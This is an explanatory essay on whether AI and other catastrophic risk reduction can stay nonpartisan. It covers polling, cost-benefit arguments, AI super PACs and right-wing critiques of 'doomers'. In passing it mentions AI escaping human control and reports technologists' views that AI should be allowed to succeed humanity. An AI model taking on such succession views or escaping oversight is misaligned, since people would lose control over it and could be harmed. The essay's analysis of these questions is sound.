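# Whether global catastrophic risk reduction can stay nonpartisan, and how existential risk comes to be framed as a left or right issue

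## Catastrophic risks, parties and polarisation: the terms of the question

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as nuclear war, an extreme pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Such risks can become partisan issues even though hardly anyone wants a catastrophe and one would kill people regardless of how they vote. Americans split along party lines over climate change and COVID-19, and AI became an openly partisan issue in the United States during 2026. The question is whether people who work to reduce these risks can keep the subject out of party conflict and, where they cannot, what makes it a cause of the left or the right. Most of the research and polling comes from the United States, whose two-party system is unusual, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

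### Catastrophic and existential risk

American law defines both terms. In 2022 Congress described global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Pielke quotes the text in *Global Existential Risks* and lists the six dangers that Congress wanted officials to assess: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would surely qualify, even if the survivors could rebuild. The lower limit is unsettled. The government's assessment, by the research organisation RAND, mentions one proposal to set it for health disasters at the death of a quarter of the population, or about two billion people.

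Existential risk is narrower. The federal code limits it to outcomes that would result in human extinction, such as an asteroid strike that leaves no survivors. Researchers usually add outcomes in which people survive but permanently and drastically lose their future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Politicians use the term more loosely. Pielke, who thinks activists overstate the climate danger, points out that the RAND assessment did not class climate change as an existential risk, although the president and several federal agencies had called it one.

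Work on the dangers of AI goes under two names. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including its escape from human control. AI ethics deals with harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation.

### Shared goals and disputed means

Political scientists have often pictured parties as points on a line from left to right. In the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 version, each voter picks the nearest party, so two parties seeking votes both move towards the voter in the middle. Donald Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, objected that American parties compete in a space "very unlike a single ideological dimension". He argued that on some matters voters all share the same goal.

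Stokes called these valence issues and distinguished them from position issues, on which people want different outcomes. In *Party strategies*, Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023) illustrate the difference with the economy. Every voter prefers a strong economy to a weak one, so on that point parties can compete only over who would manage it better. Whether to raise or cut both taxes and benefits is a position issue.

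Crime works the same way. Both parties want less of it, but their supporters disagree about remedies. In a 2018 survey cited in *Crime and Presidential Accountability* (Noble, Reeves and Webster, 2022), 47% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans rated violent crime a "very big" problem. This party gap, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on the same question, was the smallest among 18 issues. A September 2025 survey published by the Center for American Progress Action Fund (2026), a group aligned with the Democrats, covered President Donald Trump's emergency actions on crime. People who had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, sided with local officials over the president by a net 77 points, while Trump voters sided with the president by a net 52 points.

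Survival is as clear a valence issue as any. Closing schools in a pandemic, or requiring AI companies to get a licence before they train a powerful system, is a position issue, because it burdens some people more than others and gives the state more power. Everyone accepts that burglary exists, but many people doubt that AI could ever threaten humanity. Stokes's distinction doesn't cover that disagreement, because it concerns what people want, not what they believe to be true. What people want may still affect what they believe, since some people doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy, a tendency that psychologists call solution aversion.

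### How an issue becomes partisan

Politicisation occurs when an issue becomes a subject of open conflict between political camps. Noble and colleagues trace the politicisation of crime to the 1964 presidential campaign and Richard Nixon's "law and order" programme a few years later. Polarisation occurs when party supporters or leaders move towards opposed positions. One can occur without the other. After half a century of campaigning on crime, Democrats and Republicans still rated its seriousness almost identically in 2018.

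Polarisation is a change over time, so detecting it requires asking the same question repeatedly. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports answers to one such question. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. By 2025 the two groups were nearly equal, at 50% and 51%, and in June 2026 the figures were 49% and 56%. Only the change after 2025 counts as polarisation, because the earlier change closed a gap and the later one opened a smaller gap in the opposite direction.

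Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. According to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 52% of registered voters called violent crime very important to their vote that autumn, including 64% of those supporting Republican candidates and 37% of those supporting Democratic ones. Comparing this 27-point gap with the two-point gap of 2018 doesn't show that the parties drifted apart, because the 2018 question was about how bad the problem is, not how much it matters to people's vote. AI was very important to 44% of voters, well behind the economy at 84%.

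A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may follow. Someone with no opinion about federal intervention in a city's policing may form one after hearing that Trump ordered it. The split between Harris and Trump voters could reflect such cues, but it is equally consistent with voters who would have disagreed about the policy whoever had proposed it. A single poll cannot show which explanation is right.

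A party has issue ownership when the public sees it as the one that cares about an issue or handles it better. Republicans have long owned crime. Noble and colleagues report that the public trusted Republicans more than Democrats on crime in every decade from the 1970s to the 2000s, by between 4.2 and 8.5 points. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that in July 2026, 43% of adults agreed with the Republican Party on crime policy and 29% with the Democrats.

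Egan, in *Partisan Priorities*, finds that parties neither perform better nor offer more popular policies on the issues they own. They give those issues priority in lawmaking and spending, and tend to be especially rigid about them. Ownership is also neither secure nor uniform. In a 2019 survey of 1,009 adults, which researchers described on an LSE blog (2022), crime was the only one of six issues that did not follow the traditional pattern. A poll in KJZZ's *Voters want Congress to be a check on Trump* (2026) gave Republicans only a slim lead on crime by October 2026. Using nearly 15,000 Gallup interviews from 2000 to 2019, Noble and colleagues found that, among Americans anxious about crime, White respondents gave lower ratings only to Democratic presidents and Black respondents only to Republican presidents.

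Neither party owned AI as an issue in July 2026, when 23% of adults agreed with the Republicans on it, 22% with the Democrats and 51% with neither. If Egan is right, a party that came to own catastrophic risk would probably put more effort and money into reducing it, but would also be less willing to compromise on the remedies.

### Left, right and the regulation of technology

"Left" and "right" are shorthand for bundles of opinions. Magyar and colleagues describe the economic left as wanting more government intervention, redistribution and social benefits, and the economic right as preferring to leave more to markets. The labels have since come to include cultural questions. In the United States, most of the left votes Democratic and most of the right Republican, but neither camp is uniform. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Gracia, 2026) sorts Americans into nine groups by their political and cultural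 values.

Technology regulation divides both the left and the right. On the left, distrust of corporations and fear for jobs are reasons for strict rules, but hope of growth in poor districts is a reason to let the industry build. On the right, belief in free markets and rivalry with China are reasons to oppose rules, while concern for children, support for states' powers and resentment of Silicon Valley are reasons to favour them. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) shows the resulting divisions. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Trump signed an order with the same aim. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, backed a "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI", with privacy protections and limits on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, wanted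 to halt the construction of new data centres. Suspicion of technology companies is widespread. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*, reports that about seven in ten Americans think social media firms have too much political power.

### American institutions and the main actors

A bill becomes federal law when both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, pass it and the president signs it. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a presidential veto. In the Senate, a minority can also block most bills by filibuster, a refusal to end debate that takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. Neither party usually holds 60 seats, so most major laws need some votes from the other side. Certain budget bills can't be filibustered, and in 2025 Cruz tried to put a ban on state AI laws into a large Republican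 budget package. The provision was removed after resistance from both parties.

Several of the fifty states have also regulated AI. Federal pre-emption stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. A president can direct federal agencies without Congress by issuing an executive order, but any later president can cancel it. In his order on AI, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over rules it considered onerous.

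Candidates for Congress normally have to win a primary before the general election, and in most states the primary is a contest within their own party. The November 2026 midterm elections filled every House seat and about a third of the Senate. Much of the money in such races comes from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

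Four AI companies matter most to this story. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Meta, which owns Facebook, develops its own AI models. Anthropic makes Claude and has supported tougher rules than its rivals have.

The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, favours light, uniform national rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its chief opponent is the Public First network, a set of political groups that back AI safeguards (unrelated to the London polling firm Public First). Anthropic pledged the network $20 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta runs super PACs for state elections. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic committee that supports regulation. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New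 York, became Leading the Future's biggest target when he ran for Congress.

### Four meanings of "nonpartisan"

People who call catastrophic risk reduction nonpartisan may mean any of four things: that voters of all parties share the concern, that party leaders don't take opposing stands, that laws pass with votes from both sides, or that the advocates belong to no political camp. The political scientist Schneider (1978) drew part of this distinction when he sorted issues by whether they divide the public and whether the parties offer a clear choice. He treated those two properties as independent, and the four meanings are also independent of one another.

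Voters can share a concern while their leaders fight over it, as happened with crime and more recently with data centres. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 75% of voters who supported Democratic candidates disliked politicians who back building data centres nearby, and 5% liked them. Among voters who supported Republican candidates, 44% disliked such politicians and 14% liked them. Politicians' positions ranged from Sanders's moratorium to Trump's campaign against state rules.

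Bills can also fail, and the public can be divided, even when leaders avoid taking opposing positions. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the bill that LegiScan lists as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), but it died in the Senate. In 2021, years before AI became an election issue, Republicans were already 14 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly worried about it.

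The substance of that bill did become law in 2022 by another route, with support from both parties. Severe climate change was among the six dangers it covered. Yet in October 2026, 66% of Democratic-leaning voters and 15% of Republican-leaning ones called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, so legislators had agreed to study a danger whose importance their supporters disagreed about sharply. Agreeing to study a danger requires little of either party. The 60-vote rule also inflates the count of cross-party laws, because most bills without support from the other side never pass the Senate.

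Finally, advocates can avoid siding with either party and still be one side of a political fight. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* (2026) names major Trump donors among the backers of the AI super PAC Leading the Future, yet the PAC's three largest beneficiaries at that point were Democrats. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that soon afterwards it was spending to help Trump-endorsed Republicans in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. The backlash also crossed party lines, and by late October it had led the AI super PACs to change tactics, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

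Other advocates choose a party even though worry about AI is common in both. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reports that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. The alternative is a transpartisan strategy, in which advocates seek allies in both parties, who may support them for different reasons. Advocates can court both parties for years, but they cannot control whether the leaders take opposite stands and bring their voters with them.

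## The case that preventing catastrophe belongs to no party

Advocates who seek support from both parties usually start by arguing that human extinction would kill everyone, whatever their politics, and end everything that any party hopes to achieve. Conservatives could not pass on their traditions and socialists could not share out wealth, because nobody would be left to receive either. Most political disputes set people who stand to gain against people who stand to lose, but nobody would gain from extinction, so no group has an interest in bringing it about.

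The Cuban Missile Crisis nearly led to a nuclear war that would have killed President Kennedy's supporters and opponents in the same cities. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain, who thought war might already have begun, told his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and refused his consent. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a nuclear strike on the American ships would most likely have escalated to full-scale war (*The Precipice*, 2020).

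The argument works best for extinction itself. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too, but the tyrants would gain from it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would probably kill a smaller share of the rich than of everyone else. People can also profit from a risk even when nobody would profit from the disaster. A company that trains a powerful AI system keeps much of the reward if things go well, while everyone shares the danger.

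### Different moral outlooks, one conclusion

Leech (2018) argues in *Existential risk as common cause* that almost anything people value for its own sake gives them a reason to reduce the risk of extinction. Even someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living has such a reason, because extinction would end all experience of art. Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred such values, including equality and collective property as well as tradition, authority and prosperity.

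*Ethics of existential risk*, an entry on an online forum for effective altruists, lists five arguments Ord gives for this conclusion, based on the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. (Effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to found, tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.) The arguments based on the present and the future are the most familiar. A catastrophe could kill everyone now alive, and it would also prevent the lives of perhaps millions of generations to come.

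The argument from the past concerns what people owe to those who built their world. If humanity perished through neglect, Ord writes, "we would betray the trust they placed in us, their heirs". The argument from virtue treats humanity as one person. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says that a typical species lasts about a million years and that humanity is about 200,000 years old, which makes it an adolescent. Governments that plan two election cycles ahead are like a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours. Finally, if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, losing humanity would matter on a cosmic scale.

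The argument from the past should appeal to conservatives in particular. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer whom many of them regard as a founder of conservatism, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Ord has cited this idea as a reason to guard against extinction. Socialists can object that the owners of a few companies are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it.

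Religious reasons are less one-sided. People who believe that human life is sacred, or that God entrusted the world to human care, have strong reason to prevent its destruction. But a Christian commenter on Leech's essay argued that believers have somewhat less cause for concern than atheists, because God may act in the world alongside people. The commenter agreed that the far future deserves more attention than it usually gets.

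All these people could sign the same statement, but it would commit them to very little. Leech concedes that his argument shows only that reducing the risk is good. It would be the most important task only if extinction were fairly likely fairly soon and people could do something about it.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the leading approach in the field measures existential risk by the amount of future value lost, and that this relies on ethical assumptions most people don't share. One of these is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. This is a serious objection to Ord's definition of existential risk, which is based on the loss of humanity's long-term potential, because people disagree about what that potential is for. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that everyone's death would be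 bad.

### A cost-benefit argument without future generations

Longtermists are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well, and some argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because so many future people would never exist. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument. Many voters reject its premise, and it would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting Social Security (the American state pension) to pay for sealed underground colonies, even for tiny reductions in risk. Ord disagrees, since a person can value future generations and still accept limits on what a government may demand of the living.

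Shulman and Thornley propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Presidents have required American agencies to apply it to major regulations since the Reagan administration, so neither party would have to accept a new way of making decisions. The method puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for safety or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per expected death prevented, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.

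The calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and an event counts as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least five billion people. Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and AI safety research. They put its cost at less than $400 billion and judge that it would lower the risk of catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

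| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over a century | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | about 17% |
| Risk over a decade, if it stays constant | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | about 1.85% |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 (five billion deaths among nine billion people) | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
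| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost by almost $250 billion, even without counting benefits to foreigners. About 80% of the total benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. The benefit would be more than 20 times the cost if they used the $11.8 million figure, a 3% discount rate, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic.

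The least certain number is the reduction in risk, which rests on the two philosophers' judgement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the 1.85% they start from. But if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the programme would have to remove a third of the total risk to break even, which is much harder.

Their case for spending on pandemics is stronger, because it doesn't depend on forecasting something that has never happened. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is roughly 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures on their list would cost.

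Governments have failed to take this bargain, even though it looks so good. Shulman and Thornley explain that a safer world would benefit nearly everyone, but anyone who works for it bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain from preventing a disaster that voters don't expect. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds a reason from economic theory: the more likely extinction is, the less worthwhile it is to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Neither explanation involves party conflict, so prevention could go unfunded even if no one opposed it.

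### What the public thinks about extinction

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share the philosophers' concern. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. To find out why, they used a thought experiment devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. People who care mainly about the deaths should choose the first, while those who care mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members.

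| Share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Told that survivors' descendants would enjoy a far better world | 77% | 67% |

The British study had 1,251 participants and the American one 855, divided among these and two other versions of the question. Of the British participants asked about zebras instead of people, 44% thought the second step worse, which suggests that sympathy for human victims had kept those asked about people focused on the immediate deaths. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who regarded existential risk as the most important cause. Of those who answered the plain question, 86% thought the second step worse.

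So the people who work to prevent extinction and the public whose support they seek agree that it would be terrible, but mostly for different reasons. This favours Shulman and Thornley's approach, which counts deaths among the living and doesn't depend on voters caring about future generations. But the public does care somewhat about the future. In one study in Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a small, long-lasting humanity, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one.

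People can think extinction would be terrible without wanting to put its prevention first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but the question mentioned no competing goals. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Participants also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue.

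Participants ranked preventing extinction low even though they thought extinction was possible. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction within a century, and the median estimate among 143 Chinese participants was 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention should be the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be for preventing it to deserve top priority. Answering this question lowered those participants' median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave prevention no more weight against healthcare or education than the other participants did. In a further experiment with 568 people, a short course in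 multiplying a disaster's probability by the harm it would do changed neither the threshold nor the priorities.

The researchers suspect that such priorities are fairly fixed. How the question is asked may also matter, since untreated participants leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards everyday issues in the second. Neither research team set out to compare parties, and the participants came from online panels, so polls by party are a better guide to partisan differences. A politician could still conclude from these results that most voters want extinction prevented but would rather hear about everyday issues such as healthcare.

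### People who would accept human extinction or replacement

Support for human survival is broad but not universal. In Coleman and colleagues' three surveys, 7% to 9% of participants thought extinction within the next century would be good, and another 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad.

Several philosophical positions imply that human extinction would not be bad. Antinatalists believe that coming into existence is generally a harm. Some environmentalists think that humanity does more damage than good, although Leech notes that they would still have to oppose any disaster that also wiped out other species. A reader of his essay pointed out that his argument also works in reverse, because extinction would end cruelty and injustice along with art. Leech replied that few people hold avoiding such evils as their main value. He also exempts people who accept that extinction would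 be bad but don't think it their job to prevent it, such as those who put duties to family and neighbours above duties to distant strangers.

A few technologists would accept AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that AI could displace people and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist", meaning that they favour humans merely for being human. A utilitarian argument for this view is that if AI systems could live happier lives in greater numbers than people do, a world of AI systems might contain more happiness than a human one. The argument depends on AI systems being conscious, which nobody knows how to establish.

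No major party campaigns for human replacement, and few people support it. Those few matter disproportionately because some of them have helped build the companies and methods behind modern AI.

The coalition against extinction holds together partly because its members haven't had to agree on what should survive. Many people who want to prevent existential catastrophe don't insist on the survival of the human species. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that if humans evolved into a new species, that alone would be no cause for concern. Ord sometimes writes of "humanity or our rightful heirs", and he allows that these heirs might be digital beings, though he wants people to make such a choice deliberately and carefully. But a voter who believes that God made human beings in his image might regard a planned handover to machines as the catastrophe to prevent.

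### What agreement on the goal leaves open

The political disagreements that matter most are among people who all want humanity to survive. They disagree first about how likely a catastrophe is. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate that puts the yearly risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, at 0.02% to 0.5%. Over a century, that amounts to between 2% and 39%, which is a wide range given that nuclear weapons have existed since 1945.

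AI risk has even less history to estimate from. Ord's 10% is the product of two guesses: a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century, and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Rapid progress since 2020 makes the first guess look low but does little to settle the second. People who fear extinction equally can disagree about the second guess, and therefore about whether a safety rule for AI companies is a worthwhile precaution or a needless burden.

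Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $1,200 for each American over ten years, or $120 a year. Cost-benefit analysis can show that the programme's benefits exceed its costs, but not whether to fund it through income tax, sales tax, borrowing or cuts elsewhere. The left and right have long disagreed about those choices.

Some of the measures are also already partisan. The list includes restoring the limits on Iran's nuclear activity from the 2015 agreement, which Trump abandoned in 2018, and returning to a missile treaty with Russia that he left in 2019. Ord's ideas for reform could be just as contentious. In an interview with Fitch, he suggested that the United States Senate or the British House of Lords might reserve seats for representatives of future generations, which would mean taking power from others.

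People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe and the expense of preventing it may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats total ruin as an infinite harm because its effects last forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit could justify the risk. Cost-benefit analysis would instead allow the risk if the expected gains were large enough.

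The infinite-harm rule gives no guidance when every choice carries some chance of ruin. Halting AI research might prevent a system from escaping human control, but it might also delay a defence against an engineered plague. Cost-benefit analysis gives an answer, but one that depends on inputs, such as the discount rate, that people choose on other grounds. A life saved a century from now counts for about a thousandth of a life saved today at a discount rate of 7%, and about a seventh at 2%.

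*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* concludes that calculation can expose inconsistencies in policy, but that no agreed set of principles can decide every case. Voters and politicians have to decide how much danger to accept, and for what reward. Both sides of the dispute over AI claim to be saving lives. Supporters of a pause fear that AI could kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen, one of the donors behind Leading the Future, has written that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

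## The case that existential risk is a left-wing cause

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths comes from his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. In it he also listed his enemies, which he described as bad ideas rather than bad people. The list, which appears in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, begins with "existential risk" and goes on to include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "de-growth", the precautionary principle, and ESG, the practice of judging companies partly by their environmental and social record. Andreessen saw them all as names for a single campaign against technology that had lasted sixty years.

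American conservatives had opposed much of that list for years, so its wording gave them a reason to distrust warnings about AI before they had heard any argument about AI. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) objected that Andreessen had spoiled a good case, when he could have argued only that AI will prevent deaths from disease and car crashes.

Other critics on the right, some of them now in government, say that talk of catastrophe gives officials an excuse to regulate and censor, helps large companies shut out small ones, prepares the public for world government, and leaves America weaker against China.

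### Regulation, censorship and large companies

Vice President JD Vance gave the government's version of this case at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

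Vance also spoke at length about free expression, criticising the European Union's Digital Services Act for making companies police "so-called misinformation" and mocking image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech as a rejection of European rules that are precautionary and "speech-limiting". It thus treated caution about technology and limits on speech as parts of the same policy.

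Andreessen had explained the connection in an earlier essay, where he said he expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever set its limits would also limit what people could read and say. Fortune (2023) reported his warning about a small group of "partisan social engineers" who wanted that power. He was attacking rules about hate speech and misinformation, which belong to AI ethics. A rule that stops a chatbot from helping someone design a pathogen suppresses no political opinion, but a government office that can order companies to block one kind of answer could later order them to block others. Conservatives who expect progressives to staff that office therefore have a reason to oppose it.

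The complaint about large companies draws on an old idea in economics, regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company with thousands of employees can pay for audits and lawyers that would ruin a start-up, so it may welcome rules that burden them both. Vance said at the summit that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already dominate the market.

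In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was still making the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the post, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

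Anthropic would gain if regulation kept new rivals out, so the suspicion is reasonable. But if safety rules mainly protected established companies, those companies should all want them. Instead, OpenAI's president and Meta have paid for campaigns for lighter rules. California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not the start-ups Sacks wants to protect. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the theory that AI safety is a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want AI to advance faster.

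### World government and the race with China

In lectures that began in September 2025, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, argued that the Antichrist would today be someone who wants to stop science. In the Bible, the Antichrist deceives the world before its end. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that Thiel named three "legionnaires" of the Antichrist: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made existential risk a field of study; and the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

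The argument can be made without the theology. If any country could build a technology that destroys the world, only an authority over every country seems able to prevent it. Constant talk of Armageddon makes people frightened enough to accept such an authority in return for peace and safety. Once it existed, nobody could move beyond its reach. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes Thiel's remark that "one-world governance" is people's default answer to all existential risks, whether from AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons. Thiel already sees the beginnings of such a system in tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of bank transfers.

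He also thinks caution has its own dangers. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his reasoning for effective altruists, explains that he expects a world without growth to fall into conflict, because people will fight over a fixed stock of wealth. He sees AI as the only likely source of growth in the near future. By this reasoning, people should accept more risk from AI than they otherwise would.

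The proposals Thiel attacks are real. Bostrom has argued that some inventions might be so destructive that only intensive surveillance and effective global governance could keep civilisation safe, and Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on the most powerful AI systems, enforced by air strikes if necessary. But governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty for decades without creating a world state. Existential risk researchers also fear a permanent worldwide tyranny, and disagree with Thiel mainly about which danger is nearer. His own record is mixed. He once funded Yudkowsky, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that Palantir's technology could be useful to a world tyrant.

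The critics' most practical argument is that American rules bind only American companies, so a slowdown could let China, an authoritarian rival, build the most powerful systems first. In November 2025 Sacks went further and blamed AI's unpopularity in the United States on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars to spend. His evidence, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

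That poll cannot show what caused the difference. If warnings of extinction had made Americans gloomier than the Chinese, Americans should also think extinction more likely. But in the surveys by Coleman and Caviola's team, the Chinese participants gave the higher estimate. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaire donors talk about.

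The record on China is also awkward for Sacks and his allies, the technology investors and officials known as the tech right. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht notes that they resisted stricter controls on exports to China, while many people worried about AI's dangers wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

### The politics and money of effective altruists

The critics have stronger evidence about who belongs to the movement. In a 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, about 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarians. Right-leaning members may also be quicker to leave. Of the 79 people on the right or centre right who took the survey in 2022, 67 (85%) could not be matched to anyone in the 2024 results, compared with about three-quarters of those on the left and centre left. The numbers are small,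 and some of the missing people may have used a different email address.

AE Studio, a technology company, found a similar pattern when it surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, there were "virtually no" conservatives in either group. Both scored low on traditionalism, which includes respect for authority and loyalty to custom. Their scores on liberty, which includes resistance to government control, were spread around the middle, and alignment researchers valued it more than effective altruists did. An alignment researcher's liberty score was the best single predictor of their view on pausing AI. Even among alignment researchers, then, support for a pause divides along a line that separates left from right on many other issues.

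Both surveys relied on volunteers, and nobody knows the movement's true membership, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 70% to 4.5%. Given that gap, a conservative may fairly ask whose values would shape the rules, though it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

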